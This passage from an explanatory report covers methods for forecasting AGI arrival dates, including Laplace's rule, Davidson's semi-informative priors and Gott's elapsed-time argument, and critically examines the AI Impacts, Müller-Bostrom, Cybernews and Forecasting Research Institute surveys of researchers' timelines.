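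The rule follows from a thought experiment. Suppose we throw a ball at random onto a table one metre wide, and it lands $p$ metres from the left edge. We then throw another ball at random for each year of research, and count the year as a success if its ball lands to the left of the first one. Every year then has the same unknown chance of success, $p$, as Laplace required.

If $m$ years have all failed, the first ball must be the leftmost of $m+1$ balls. Any of the balls is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance of this is $1/(m+1)$. By the same reasoning, the chance of $m+n$ failures in a row is $1/(m+n+1)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of $n$ more failures after $m$ failures, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

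$$P(\text{success in the next } n \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{m+1}{m+n+1} = \frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After 70 failures, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12.3%.

The rule looks much worse if you apply it in 1956. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have chosen those odds. The early figures also depend on the unit of time. If each month counts as an attempt, rather than each year, the chance in the first ten years rises to 99%.

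To repair the rule, let the forecaster choose the probability of success on the first trial, $f$. After $k$ failures, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a chance of $1/(k+2)$. So a forecaster who wants to start at $f$ can pretend that $1/f - 2$ failures had already happened before 1956. Adding these to the $m$ real failures gives

$$P(\text{success in the next } n \text{ trials}) = \frac{n}{1/f - 1 + m + n}.$$

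Laplace's original rule uses $f = 1/2$ and no imaginary failures. Setting $f = 1/300$ adds 298 imaginary failures, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10/379, or 2.6%.

Researchers' 70 years of failure to build AGI is strong evidence against people who expected it to be easy, but it barely affects the forecast of anyone who expected it to take centuries. Under the formula, those failures cut the ten-year probability from 91% to 12.3% for someone who started with $f = 1/2$, but only from 3.2% to 2.6% for someone who started with $f = 1/300$. People often cite the failures as a reason AGI can't be close, but a forecaster with a very low probability must have got it mostly from $f$.

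### How Davidson chose the first-trial probability

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a full forecast on this formula for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was told once a year how much effort was going into AI research and whether AGI existed yet, but nothing about what AI systems could do. He then asked how likely this person, in 2021, should have thought AGI was by the end of 2036.

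He chose $f$ by looking at how often other efforts succeed, using four reference classes. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to supply such a rate.

| Reference class | Evidence | Yearly chance at the start, $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes, with a median of 75 years to completion | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 |
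| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten, of which he expected fewer than 0.5 to arrive within ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open one has about one chance in 170 of being solved in the next year | About 1/170 |

Davidson thought the first class was the most relevant. The conjectures had the best data, but he trusted them least because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher". That guess implies a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years of effort and a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. His range gives 1.5% to 9% by 2036. He described all four arguments as fairly weak.

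He also examined how quickly failure should lower the estimate. In the formula above, a hundred failures cut a yearly chance of 1/100 to 1/200. He thought a version that cut it to 1/1,100 went much too far, and one that cut it only to 1/110 did not go nearly far enough, but he was willing to accept a drop to 1/300. When $f$ is 1/300, using that last version instead of the formula above lowers the 2036 figure by less than one percentage point.

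### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when tens of thousands did. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He used percentages because he did not know even roughly how much work AGI would take, and thought that going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 was about as likely to produce it as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

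He then had to decide how many of these trials fit into a year. He assumed that research effort in an ordinary field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, and that his original $f$ suited a field like that. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year. At that pace, each calendar year of AI research contains about two and a half ordinary years' worth of trials. The 64 years to 2020 become 160 failures, the 16 years to 2036 become 40 further chances, and the formula gives

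$$\frac{40}{299 + 160 + 40} \approx 8\%.$$

That is double the figure for calendar years. The faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but when $f$ is as low as 1/300, the extra chances matter more.

His last type of trial was a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. His estimate rose to 15%, with a range of 2% to 25%, partly because computing power had grown faster than the number of researchers and he expected developers to spend far more on it by 2036. It also rose because he gave half the weight in this calculation to a version in which the search for AGI began only when computers became roughly powerful enough to run a brain, which excludes most of the earlier failures.

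Davidson's final forecast gave each of the three types of trial a 30% weight, with the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how likely each made it that AGI would not arrive by 2020. This adjustment can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster counts calendar years and gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. After 64 years without AGI, the weight on 1/10 drops to about 7%, because someone who believed it would have expected AGI by then. The adjustment lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

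His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With sceptical choices throughout, he got 1% and 5%, and with aggressive ones 18% and 35%. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would drop to 4.6%, mainly because fewer years would be left.

### Does research work like a series of draws?

An obvious objection is that AI research is unlike an annual lottery, because researchers build on earlier work and nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were. Davidson discussed this objection in his report and in his reply to two academic reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

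He tested it by supposing that AGI has several independent parts and arrives only when researchers have solved them all. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same. This made success much less likely in the early years and slightly more likely in the later ones. With $f = 1/300$ in the original version, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred.

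This seems to answer the objection only because the isolated forecaster doesn't know how many parts are left. For all they know, researchers have solved all but one. Davidson also calculated the probability for a forecaster who does know. If three independent parts have been unsolved since 1956, and each gets Laplace's generous $f = 1/2$, the chance of finishing all three by 2036 is only 0.8%, compared with 20% if a single part remains. So the lottery is a reasonable stand-in for cumulative research only if the forecaster has no idea how much is left.

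Reviewers proposed other reference classes. One contained ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Another was based on the time from first idea to working machine, such as the time between the ancient Greeks imagining flight and the Wright brothers achieving it. Davidson did not calculate $f$ for either, but the ancient ambitions would surely lower it.

### Gott's argument from elapsed time

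The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an even simpler method in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the moment of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that half, the Wall would have had three times its age left to stand, or 24 years. At the end, it would have had a third of its age left, or two years and eight months. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit, within that range.

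If the search for AGI has lasted $m$ years and we are at a random point in it, the chance that it ends within the next $n$ years is $n/(m+n)$. With $m = 70$ and $n = 10$, that is 12.5%, almost the same as Laplace's 12.3%. The agreement isn't independent support, because both methods leave out any prior knowledge about how long such things last. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month, where it would be silly to guess that it will stand for only one more, since we know that most buildings last far longer. AGI researchers in 1956 had less evidence than builders do, but they knew that ambitious research is usually slow.

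Gott's method also requires that the search end in success, although researchers could give up. The result depends on what you count. Someone could assume that each of us is a random person among those who have worked on AI, rather than that we live in a random year of the search. If the total amount of work ever done on AI grows by 11% a year, it doubles about every seven years, and Gott's reasoning gives even odds that the search will end within that time. Counting calendar years instead gives even odds that it will end within 70 years. Davidson rejected a similar method that treats each researcher-year as a trial. If the field kept growing, someone using that method would be just as hopeful after a thousand years of failure.

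### How much the choices matter

The table below applies the formula to the ten years from 2026 to 2035, counting each calendar year as one trial. Davidson considered each of the start dates in the table. Around 1650, philosophers were beginning to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols, and around 2000 a computer with roughly the processing power of a brain first became affordable, at about a billion dollars.

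| First-trial probability | Search began in 1650 | Search began in 1956 | Search began in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2.6% | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| 1/100 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date greatly affects the estimate from Laplace's rule but has little effect on one that starts at 1/1,000. The 1650 column also exaggerates the effect of an early start, because there was much less technical progress in a seventeenth-century year than in a recent one. When Davidson weighted years by measures such as economic growth, even a search that began in 5000 BC had only 140 to 220 trials before 1956. Changing what counts as a trial can have a larger effect than changing the start date. With $f = 1/300$ and a 1956 start, counting researchers' effort instead of calendar years raises the ten-year chance from 2.6% to 5%.

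The choice of reference class causes the most trouble. Every event belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the data don't determine which class is right, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. AGI can be classed as an ambitious technology, a hard problem in computer science, a way to automate work or an old dream. Even within his favourite class, Davidson allowed values of $f$ from 1/3,000 to 1/50, which give ten-year chances from 0.3% to 7.8%. All eleven of his examples are successes. He tried to correct for this, but nobody has a complete list of the fields that failed.

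Still, the method limits the starting probabilities a forecaster can reasonably choose. It is hard to justify more than about 10% for the next ten years without supposing that AGI looked easy in 1956 or that the real search began recently, or a figure as low as 0.01% without supposing that AGI looked close to impossible. A few per cent is a sensible place to start, but someone in 2026 also knows what AI systems can do, which Davidson deliberately left out.

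### The case against giving a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that some probability estimates are worse than having no estimate. Their subject is the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They think a forecaster could try to justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail.

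One way to set a starting probability is by induction from past cases. Car insurers can use records of similar drivers, and although the answer depends on which drivers they pick, it might vary by only 20% or so. Extinction by AI has no comparable record. Another way is deduction from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, but there is nothing like this for AI. Forecasters are therefore left with their own judgement. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, a pessimistic AI expert and an optimistic generalist forecaster could differ by a factor of at least 100 on the risk of extinction by 2100, even after months of trying to persuade each other.

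A forecaster could have a good track record and still greatly exaggerate the probability of rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

The point about theory applies in full to AGI dates. The point about past cases applies only in part, because people have built many difficult technologies, whereas they have never gone extinct. Davidson's classes therefore contain real cases, though they are poor guides. The argument about track records applies least, because it concerns very small probabilities. It would matter to someone choosing between 0.01% and 1% for AGI within ten years, but much less to someone choosing between 10% and 40%.

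Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can forecast AI's performance on tests or its economic effects, and that success with earlier milestones is evidence of skill with later ones. They object to forecasts of AGI because nobody agrees on what would count as AGI. They cite a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. Forecasters gave this a 96% probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought had little to do with whether AI could replace workers.

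Their standard also applies only to governments. A state that restricts people, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a reason they could accept, and they don't think an expert's guess of 10% qualifies. They have no objection to companies or academics using such forecasts, and they accept that a government needs less justification for cheap precautions. This seems right, because a ministry can reasonably spend a small sum based on a rough prior that would be a terrible basis for a ban.

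### Using a range

A forecaster who finds a single number too precise can give a range. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that analysts of AI risk can express uncertainty in ways other than a probability. Philosophers have studied one alternative, imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities. If every $f$ from 1/1,000 to 1/100 seems defensible, the forecaster puts the chance of AGI in the next ten years between 0.9% and 5.6%, without favouring any value in that range.

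Giving a range is more honest than giving "2.6%", which suggests a precision that nobody has. But the forecaster then has to defend two numbers, and the ends of Davidson's range were as much a matter of judgement as its middle. Widening the range to be safe creates another problem. If $f$ could be anything between 0 and 1, then after 70 failures the ten-year chance lies between 0 and 12.5%. More failures would lower the top of that range but leave the bottom at zero, so a forecaster who starts with so wide a range can't learn from failure that AGI is possible but slow.

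### Do decisions imply probabilities anyway?

Defenders of numerical probabilities reply that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a ministry could spend £1 million on an emergency plan that would save £50 million if AGI arrived within ten years. The plan is worth buying if the chance of that is above 2%, so a ministry that turns it down is acting as though the chance were lower, even if it says the chance is too uncertain to estimate.

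This is partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policies restricting AI development are "likely to increase" the risk of extinction, which is a judgement of probability without a figure. But one decision shows very little. We can infer at most that the ministry puts the chance below 2%, and even that inference could be wrong, because the ministry may simply have run out of money.

You can infer an exact probability from someone's choices only if you have a great many choices that are consistent with each other. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if they had precise probabilities. One rule is that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone with imprecise probabilities rejects that rule, so the proof doesn't show that they are wrong.

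The philosopher Adam Elga found a better argument against using a range of probabilities. Suppose a person is offered a bet that pays $15 if AGI doesn't arrive within ten years and loses $10 if it does, then a second bet that pays $15 if AGI does arrive in that time and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if their probability of AGI arriving ranges from 10% to 80%, they may be allowed to refuse both and forgo the $5, because each bet has an expected loss at one end of the range. They can avoid this by considering the bets together, though it is hard to say why they should if they have already decided on the first when the second is offered.

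Many practical decisions don't need an exact probability, whichever side is right about rationality. With a range of 0.9% to 5.6%, the £1 million plan is worth buying if it would save more than about £110 million and not worth buying if it would save less than about £18 million. The ministry has to narrow the range or choose on other grounds only if the saving falls between those figures. Planners can also prepare without agreeing on a probability, and Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners already do this for a war over Taiwan.

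## Reading surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Davidson's isolated forecaster had to estimate a date for AGI without knowing what AI systems could do. AI researchers know a lot about what these systems can do, and people have been asking them for dates since Donald Michie's poll in the early 1970s. Headlines reduce the answers to a single year, such as 2042. That year can move by years or decades depending on who replied, how the question described the event and how the organisers averaged the replies.

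### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. According to the group's *FAQ* on its methods, it writes to every author it can contact from a set of leading publication venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. The first two rounds covered NeurIPS and ICML, two big machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the group added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

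| Round | Responses analysed | Response rate | HLMI median | FAOL median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round. The 2022 round has two medians for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts first announced 2059, but the paper on the 2023 round describes its own median of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous result, which implies 2060. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 round until September 2026, and the figures for it come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026).

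For that round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Dividing 1,580 by 19,874 gives a response rate of 8%, which is too low because the 19,874 presumably still includes people who were invited by mistake and never replied.

The median forecast was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are elapsed time, and the other 19 came from researchers predicting an earlier date. Most of that 19-year change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two, but AI Impacts also went from two venues to six, so some of the change could have come from asking different people. The five-year change between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret because the venues stayed the same, though a smaller share of people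 replied.

Surveying the same people again helps show whether forecasts changed because respondents changed their minds or because different people answered. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019. The respondents' combined median forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, whereas forecasts in the later AI Impacts rounds moved earlier. The group was so small that even a 14-year change was not statistically significant.

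All these medians also assume that science continues without major disruption, as AI Impacts instructs respondents to do, but headlines leave this out. Respondents are supposed to ignore the possibility that a war or a ban on large training runs might delay HLMI by twenty years, so a forecaster who takes such events seriously should expect a later date than the survey's.

### From three answers to one year

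Each respondent supplies either three years or three probabilities, and AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a type of smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to those three points. The fitted curve gives that person's probability for every year, including years such as 2047 that they may not have mentioned.

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 years and 35% within 40. A gamma curve with a constant chance of about 1.07% a year fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after about 64 years. But the researcher said nothing about any date that far away, and might think that 35% is nearly as high as the probability will ever get. Gamma curves can't represent that view, because they all eventually climb to 100%.

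When respondents name a year for each of three probabilities, a curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three points. If someone answered "2045" for a 50% chance, their fitted curve may reach 50% in some other year.

AI Impacts then averages the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. The headline year is the one in which the mean reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 95%, 40% and 30% for HLMI by 2050. The mean is 55%, so the headline year is before 2050, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later. The median is 40%, so using it instead would put the headline year after 2050.

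Tom Adamczewski reworked the 2023 answers in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He used curves flexible enough to follow each person's answers, took the median across people instead of the mean, and combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. The table shows the years in which each version reaches a given probability. (His recalculation of the original FAOL curve gives a median of 2110, slightly different from the published 2116.)

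| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Researchers probably have no opinion about the year 2843, which comes from extending curves far beyond the answers they gave. The mean is also sensitive to a minority who gave very late dates. Taking the median removes much of their influence, which is one reason the bottom row covers only 55 years. But this narrow range could mislead readers into thinking that researchers roughly agree. Adamczewski thinks analysts should show how widely individual answers vary, and considers this one of the most important changes he made.

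The first column is the most relevant to a planner concerned with the next ten years. The original HLMI analysis reaches a 20% probability in 2031, while Adamczewski's combined analysis reaches it in 2048, although both start from the same questionnaires.

### Tasks and occupations

The median forecast for FAOL was later than the median for HLMI by 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. HLMI covers every task, and an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be very close to it. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. Yet the average probability of arrival by around 2050 was a little over 50% for HLMI and just under 20% for FAOL.

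AI Impacts assigns versions of a question at random, so the groups that answered each version should have had similar beliefs, and the wording must have produced most of the difference between their answers. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how the questions are asked may contribute.

One possible reason is that the questions bring different things to mind. Before respondents reach the question about all occupations, they have to consider particular ones, including one they expect to be among the last that machines take over. Similarly, a homeowner asked when a renovation will be finished may say "by summer", but is likely to give a later date if first asked which room will take longest.

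The last few tasks can also take a large share of the total time to automate. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Their median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI systems would be able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. This may help explain the AI Impacts gap if thinking about occupations makes people concentrate on the last 1% of tasks, while "every task" makes them picture a generally capable machine.

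A respondent might also reasonably think that a job involves more than its tasks. For example, a surgeon has to take responsibility for an operation, and a manager has to win people's trust. AI Impacts' instruction to think only about feasibility should exclude these considerations, but some respondents may not follow it. This could explain a difference of some years, but probably not 56 years.

The HLMI figure gets nearly all the attention. In *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), AI Impacts admitted that leaving the FAOL answers out of its headline forecast was biased, and Adamczewski found that people have since reported the HLMI curve far more widely. There is no good reason to prefer it, so a forecaster who quotes the HLMI date of 2042 should also quote the FAOL date of 2098.

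### Asking for a year or for a probability

Someone with settled beliefs should give the same forecast whether a survey asks for the year that matches a given probability or the probability for a given year, since both answers describe the same curve. In the AI Impacts surveys, however, respondents asked for probabilities have tended to give later forecasts than those asked for years.

Nobody has established why the two question formats produce different answers. One possible reason is that people asked for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving have to name some year, and so more or less accept that it is coming. People asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year can express doubt by writing 1%. AI Impacts combines both halves of its sample, so its headline year falls between the years the two formats would give separately. Surveys that only ask for years probably get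 somewhat earlier dates than they would if they asked for probabilities.

Wording may matter even more when probabilities are tiny. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about the risk of human extinction. They gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Those answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the usual question. Grace says that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once, and she doubts that people would stick to the lower numbers. But if the effect is real, it also affects sceptics who put the chance of AGI within ten years at 0.01%, since their figure could depend heavily on how they framed the question.

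### What inconsistent answers measure

The same population answered 2047 to one question and 2116 to another that should have an earlier answer, so most researchers probably don't have a date in mind until someone asks. The AI Impacts questionnaire takes about a quarter of an hour, and a respondent who has never thought about HLMI has perhaps a minute or two to come up with three numbers. The survey records these quick estimates, which depend on whatever the question has just brought to mind.

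We would expect AI researchers' timelines to depend on how a question is worded, because they have no theory of intelligence from which to calculate a date. Astronomers can calculate when an eclipse will happen, so rewording the question would not change their answer.

AI Impacts acknowledges most of this in its FAQ, where it calls the predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and adds that individual forecasts differ so much that most of them must be badly wrong, even if their average turns out to be accurate. Grace defends collecting them anyway, partly because governments already assume some view of the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology. She would rather they heard from thousands of well-informed people than relied on an unacknowledged guess.

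Changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, just as a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high still shows which days are warmer. AI Impacts has kept the wording of its survey questions almost identical since 2016. Whatever the HLMI and FAOL questions measure, the answers to both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI median by about 13 years and the FAOL median by 48. Both moved earlier again in 2024. From 2016 to 2022, however, the HLMI date hardly changed and the FAOL date got later, so the dates did not move steadily earlier over the whole period.

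### Who replies

Ninety per cent of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply. Suppose half of those who did reply expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before 2045. The share of everyone invited who expects it by then could be anywhere from 5%, if all the non-respondents expect it later, to 95%, if they all expect it earlier. The replies alone can't narrow that range. To trust the result, you have to assume that researchers' opinions about dates have little to do with whether they reply.

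AI Impacts did a good deal to reduce the risk of a skewed sample. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents got about $50, and people who did not answer got repeated reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, so few can have quit because they disliked the subject once they saw it. A response rate of 10% to 15% is also normal for a mailing of this size. Based on an analysis of 199 surveys, AI Impacts expected about 10% when inviting more than 20,000 people. A normal response rate does not rule out a skewed sample, however.

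Most of AI Impacts' evidence on nonresponse bias concerns extinction risk, because critics have attacked that result, but one finding bears on dates. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found a median expected wait for HLMI of 30 years among Asian respondents and 74 years among North Americans. If everyone invited had responded, this regional difference alone would probably have made the forecast slightly earlier.

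The other known gap is in coverage of the companies building the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports AI Impacts' own warning that it probably undersampled researchers at these companies, who now publish less at the six venues. Leaders of those companies expect much faster progress than most experts do. If their staff lean the same way, including more of them would make the median forecast earlier, but it is less clear that it would make it more accurate. These researchers have seen systems that nobody outside has used, but they also chose to join companies whose value depends on AGI arriving soon, and many people who think it is far away will have gone elsewhere.

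A simpler problem is that the answers are old. AI Impacts published the survey 21 months after collecting responses, and the researchers who said 2042 had not seen GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Who gets an invitation

The organiser's choice of whom to ask can matter more than who replies. Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013, which set a lower bar for HLMI than AI Impacts does, went to four groups:

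| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on AGI and its impacts | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| All four | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

Journalists quoted the overall figure, 2040. This was also the answer from attendees of the AGI conferences, the largest group, who made up over 40% of respondents. The other three groups all said 2048 or later. People who attend a conference on AGI have thought about it more than most, but they probably also attend because they find AGI plausible and interesting.

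Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the same pattern across three conferences in 2018. ICML and IJCAI covered machine learning and AI in general, while HLAI was about human-level AI. People at HLAI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them.

In a February 2026 poll, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees when AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving. The median of the 59 published answers was 2033. In the discussion under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one commenter objected that the organisers had chosen people partly for their shared beliefs, given them memos arguing for some of those beliefs, and then presented the poll as what leaders in the field think. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The poll is useful for finding out what that community believes, but it is close to worthless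 as a sample of expert opinion.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore within five years, compared with about 2042 in AI Impacts' latest round. Part of the difference comes from the definition, because Cybernews required only a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Its respondents had also seen nearly two more years of progress than those in the AI Impacts survey. With so small a sample, chance alone could move the 22% up or down by about eight points.

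The Cybernews poll is most interesting for a combination of answers. Of the 103 researchers, 54 said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said that it exists already or will within five years. At least 19 people must have said both. That seems contradictory only if breakthroughs always take a long time. (Some of the 19 may have thought that the breakthrough had already happened.)

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

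The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys the same people every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

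The institute surveys a fixed panel, so it can see whether individuals change their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small for a nine-month period in which AI systems improved a great deal, though the panel may have expected much of that improvement.

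The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises the panel's most recent AGI forecast, from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

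The post's main text defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote gives a shorter, stricter definition, in which a system must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panel probably saw the longer definition, because the institute spells out its thresholds when describing the question and says that the 80% is "according to this definition". Anyone relying on the forecast should check the question's wording, because a system could outperform 90% of professionals long before it outperformed the best one.

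Readers often quote 2050 as the panel's median date for AGI. But it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 at all, which the experts thought had a one-in-five chance of not happening. If $F(t)$ is the probability that it has happened by year $t$, given that it happens before 2100, then the overall probability is

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = 0.8 \times F(t).$$

This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability reaches 50% when $F(t)$ is $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% at 2050 and the 75% at 2065. Linear interpolation between those two points puts the overall median at 2057 or 2058.

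That figure is rough, partly because of the straight line and partly because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of answers to separate questions and may come from different people. For example, a panel might have three members. Alice is certain that AGI will come before 2100, and her median year is 2050. Bob gives it an 80% chance and, if it comes, expects it around 2030. Carol gives it a 50% chance and, if it comes, expects it around 2080. The median probability is 80% and the median year is 2050, so the formula gives a 40% chance by 2050. But Alice's probability for 2050 is 50%, Bob's is higher and Carol's is lower, so the panel's median is 50%. To get the right answer, the institute would have to combine each person's two answers before taking the median.

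LEAP's date of 2057 is about fifteen years later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though LEAP describes an easier target in two ways. HLMI, the AI Impacts target, includes physical work such as bricklaying and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP leaves out physical work and allows a system to cost five times as much. These differences should have made LEAP's date earlier, so they don't explain the gap, although definitions are the usual explanation when forecasts disagree. Some of the gap may come from who was on the panel, and some from LEAP giving them a way to say that AGI might not come this century. The panel also had to predict a vote.

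### Predicting a vote

Somebody has to judge whether AGI has arrived, and experts may disagree, as they did over Astra. LEAP therefore asks about its own panellists' opinions, because a majority vote of a known group at least produces an answer. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution, and it has already caused one serious misreading.

In an early survey, the institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked respondents to predict what share of the panel would eventually say each one best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first full report, presented this as the probability that the scenario would occur.

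Two panellists can predict the same vote share for "rapid" but disagree about how likely it is to win a majority. One might be sure that 23% of colleagues will vote for "rapid" and the rest for something slower. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everybody will vote for "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible, while the second gives it a 23% chance. Nobody can therefore work out from the survey answers what probability they give to a majority.

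Commenters pointed this out under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that announced the project, and a pseudonymous writer called titotal apparently played an important part. The institute accepted the criticism in November 2025 and changed its report. In the current version, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Older copies may still have the original wording.

The 2026 question on AGI avoids this fault because it asked for the probability of a single event, that more than half the panel would agree AGI had been achieved. That agreement could come well after AGI itself, though. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2045, should answer 2045.

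## Checking past predictions of human-level AI

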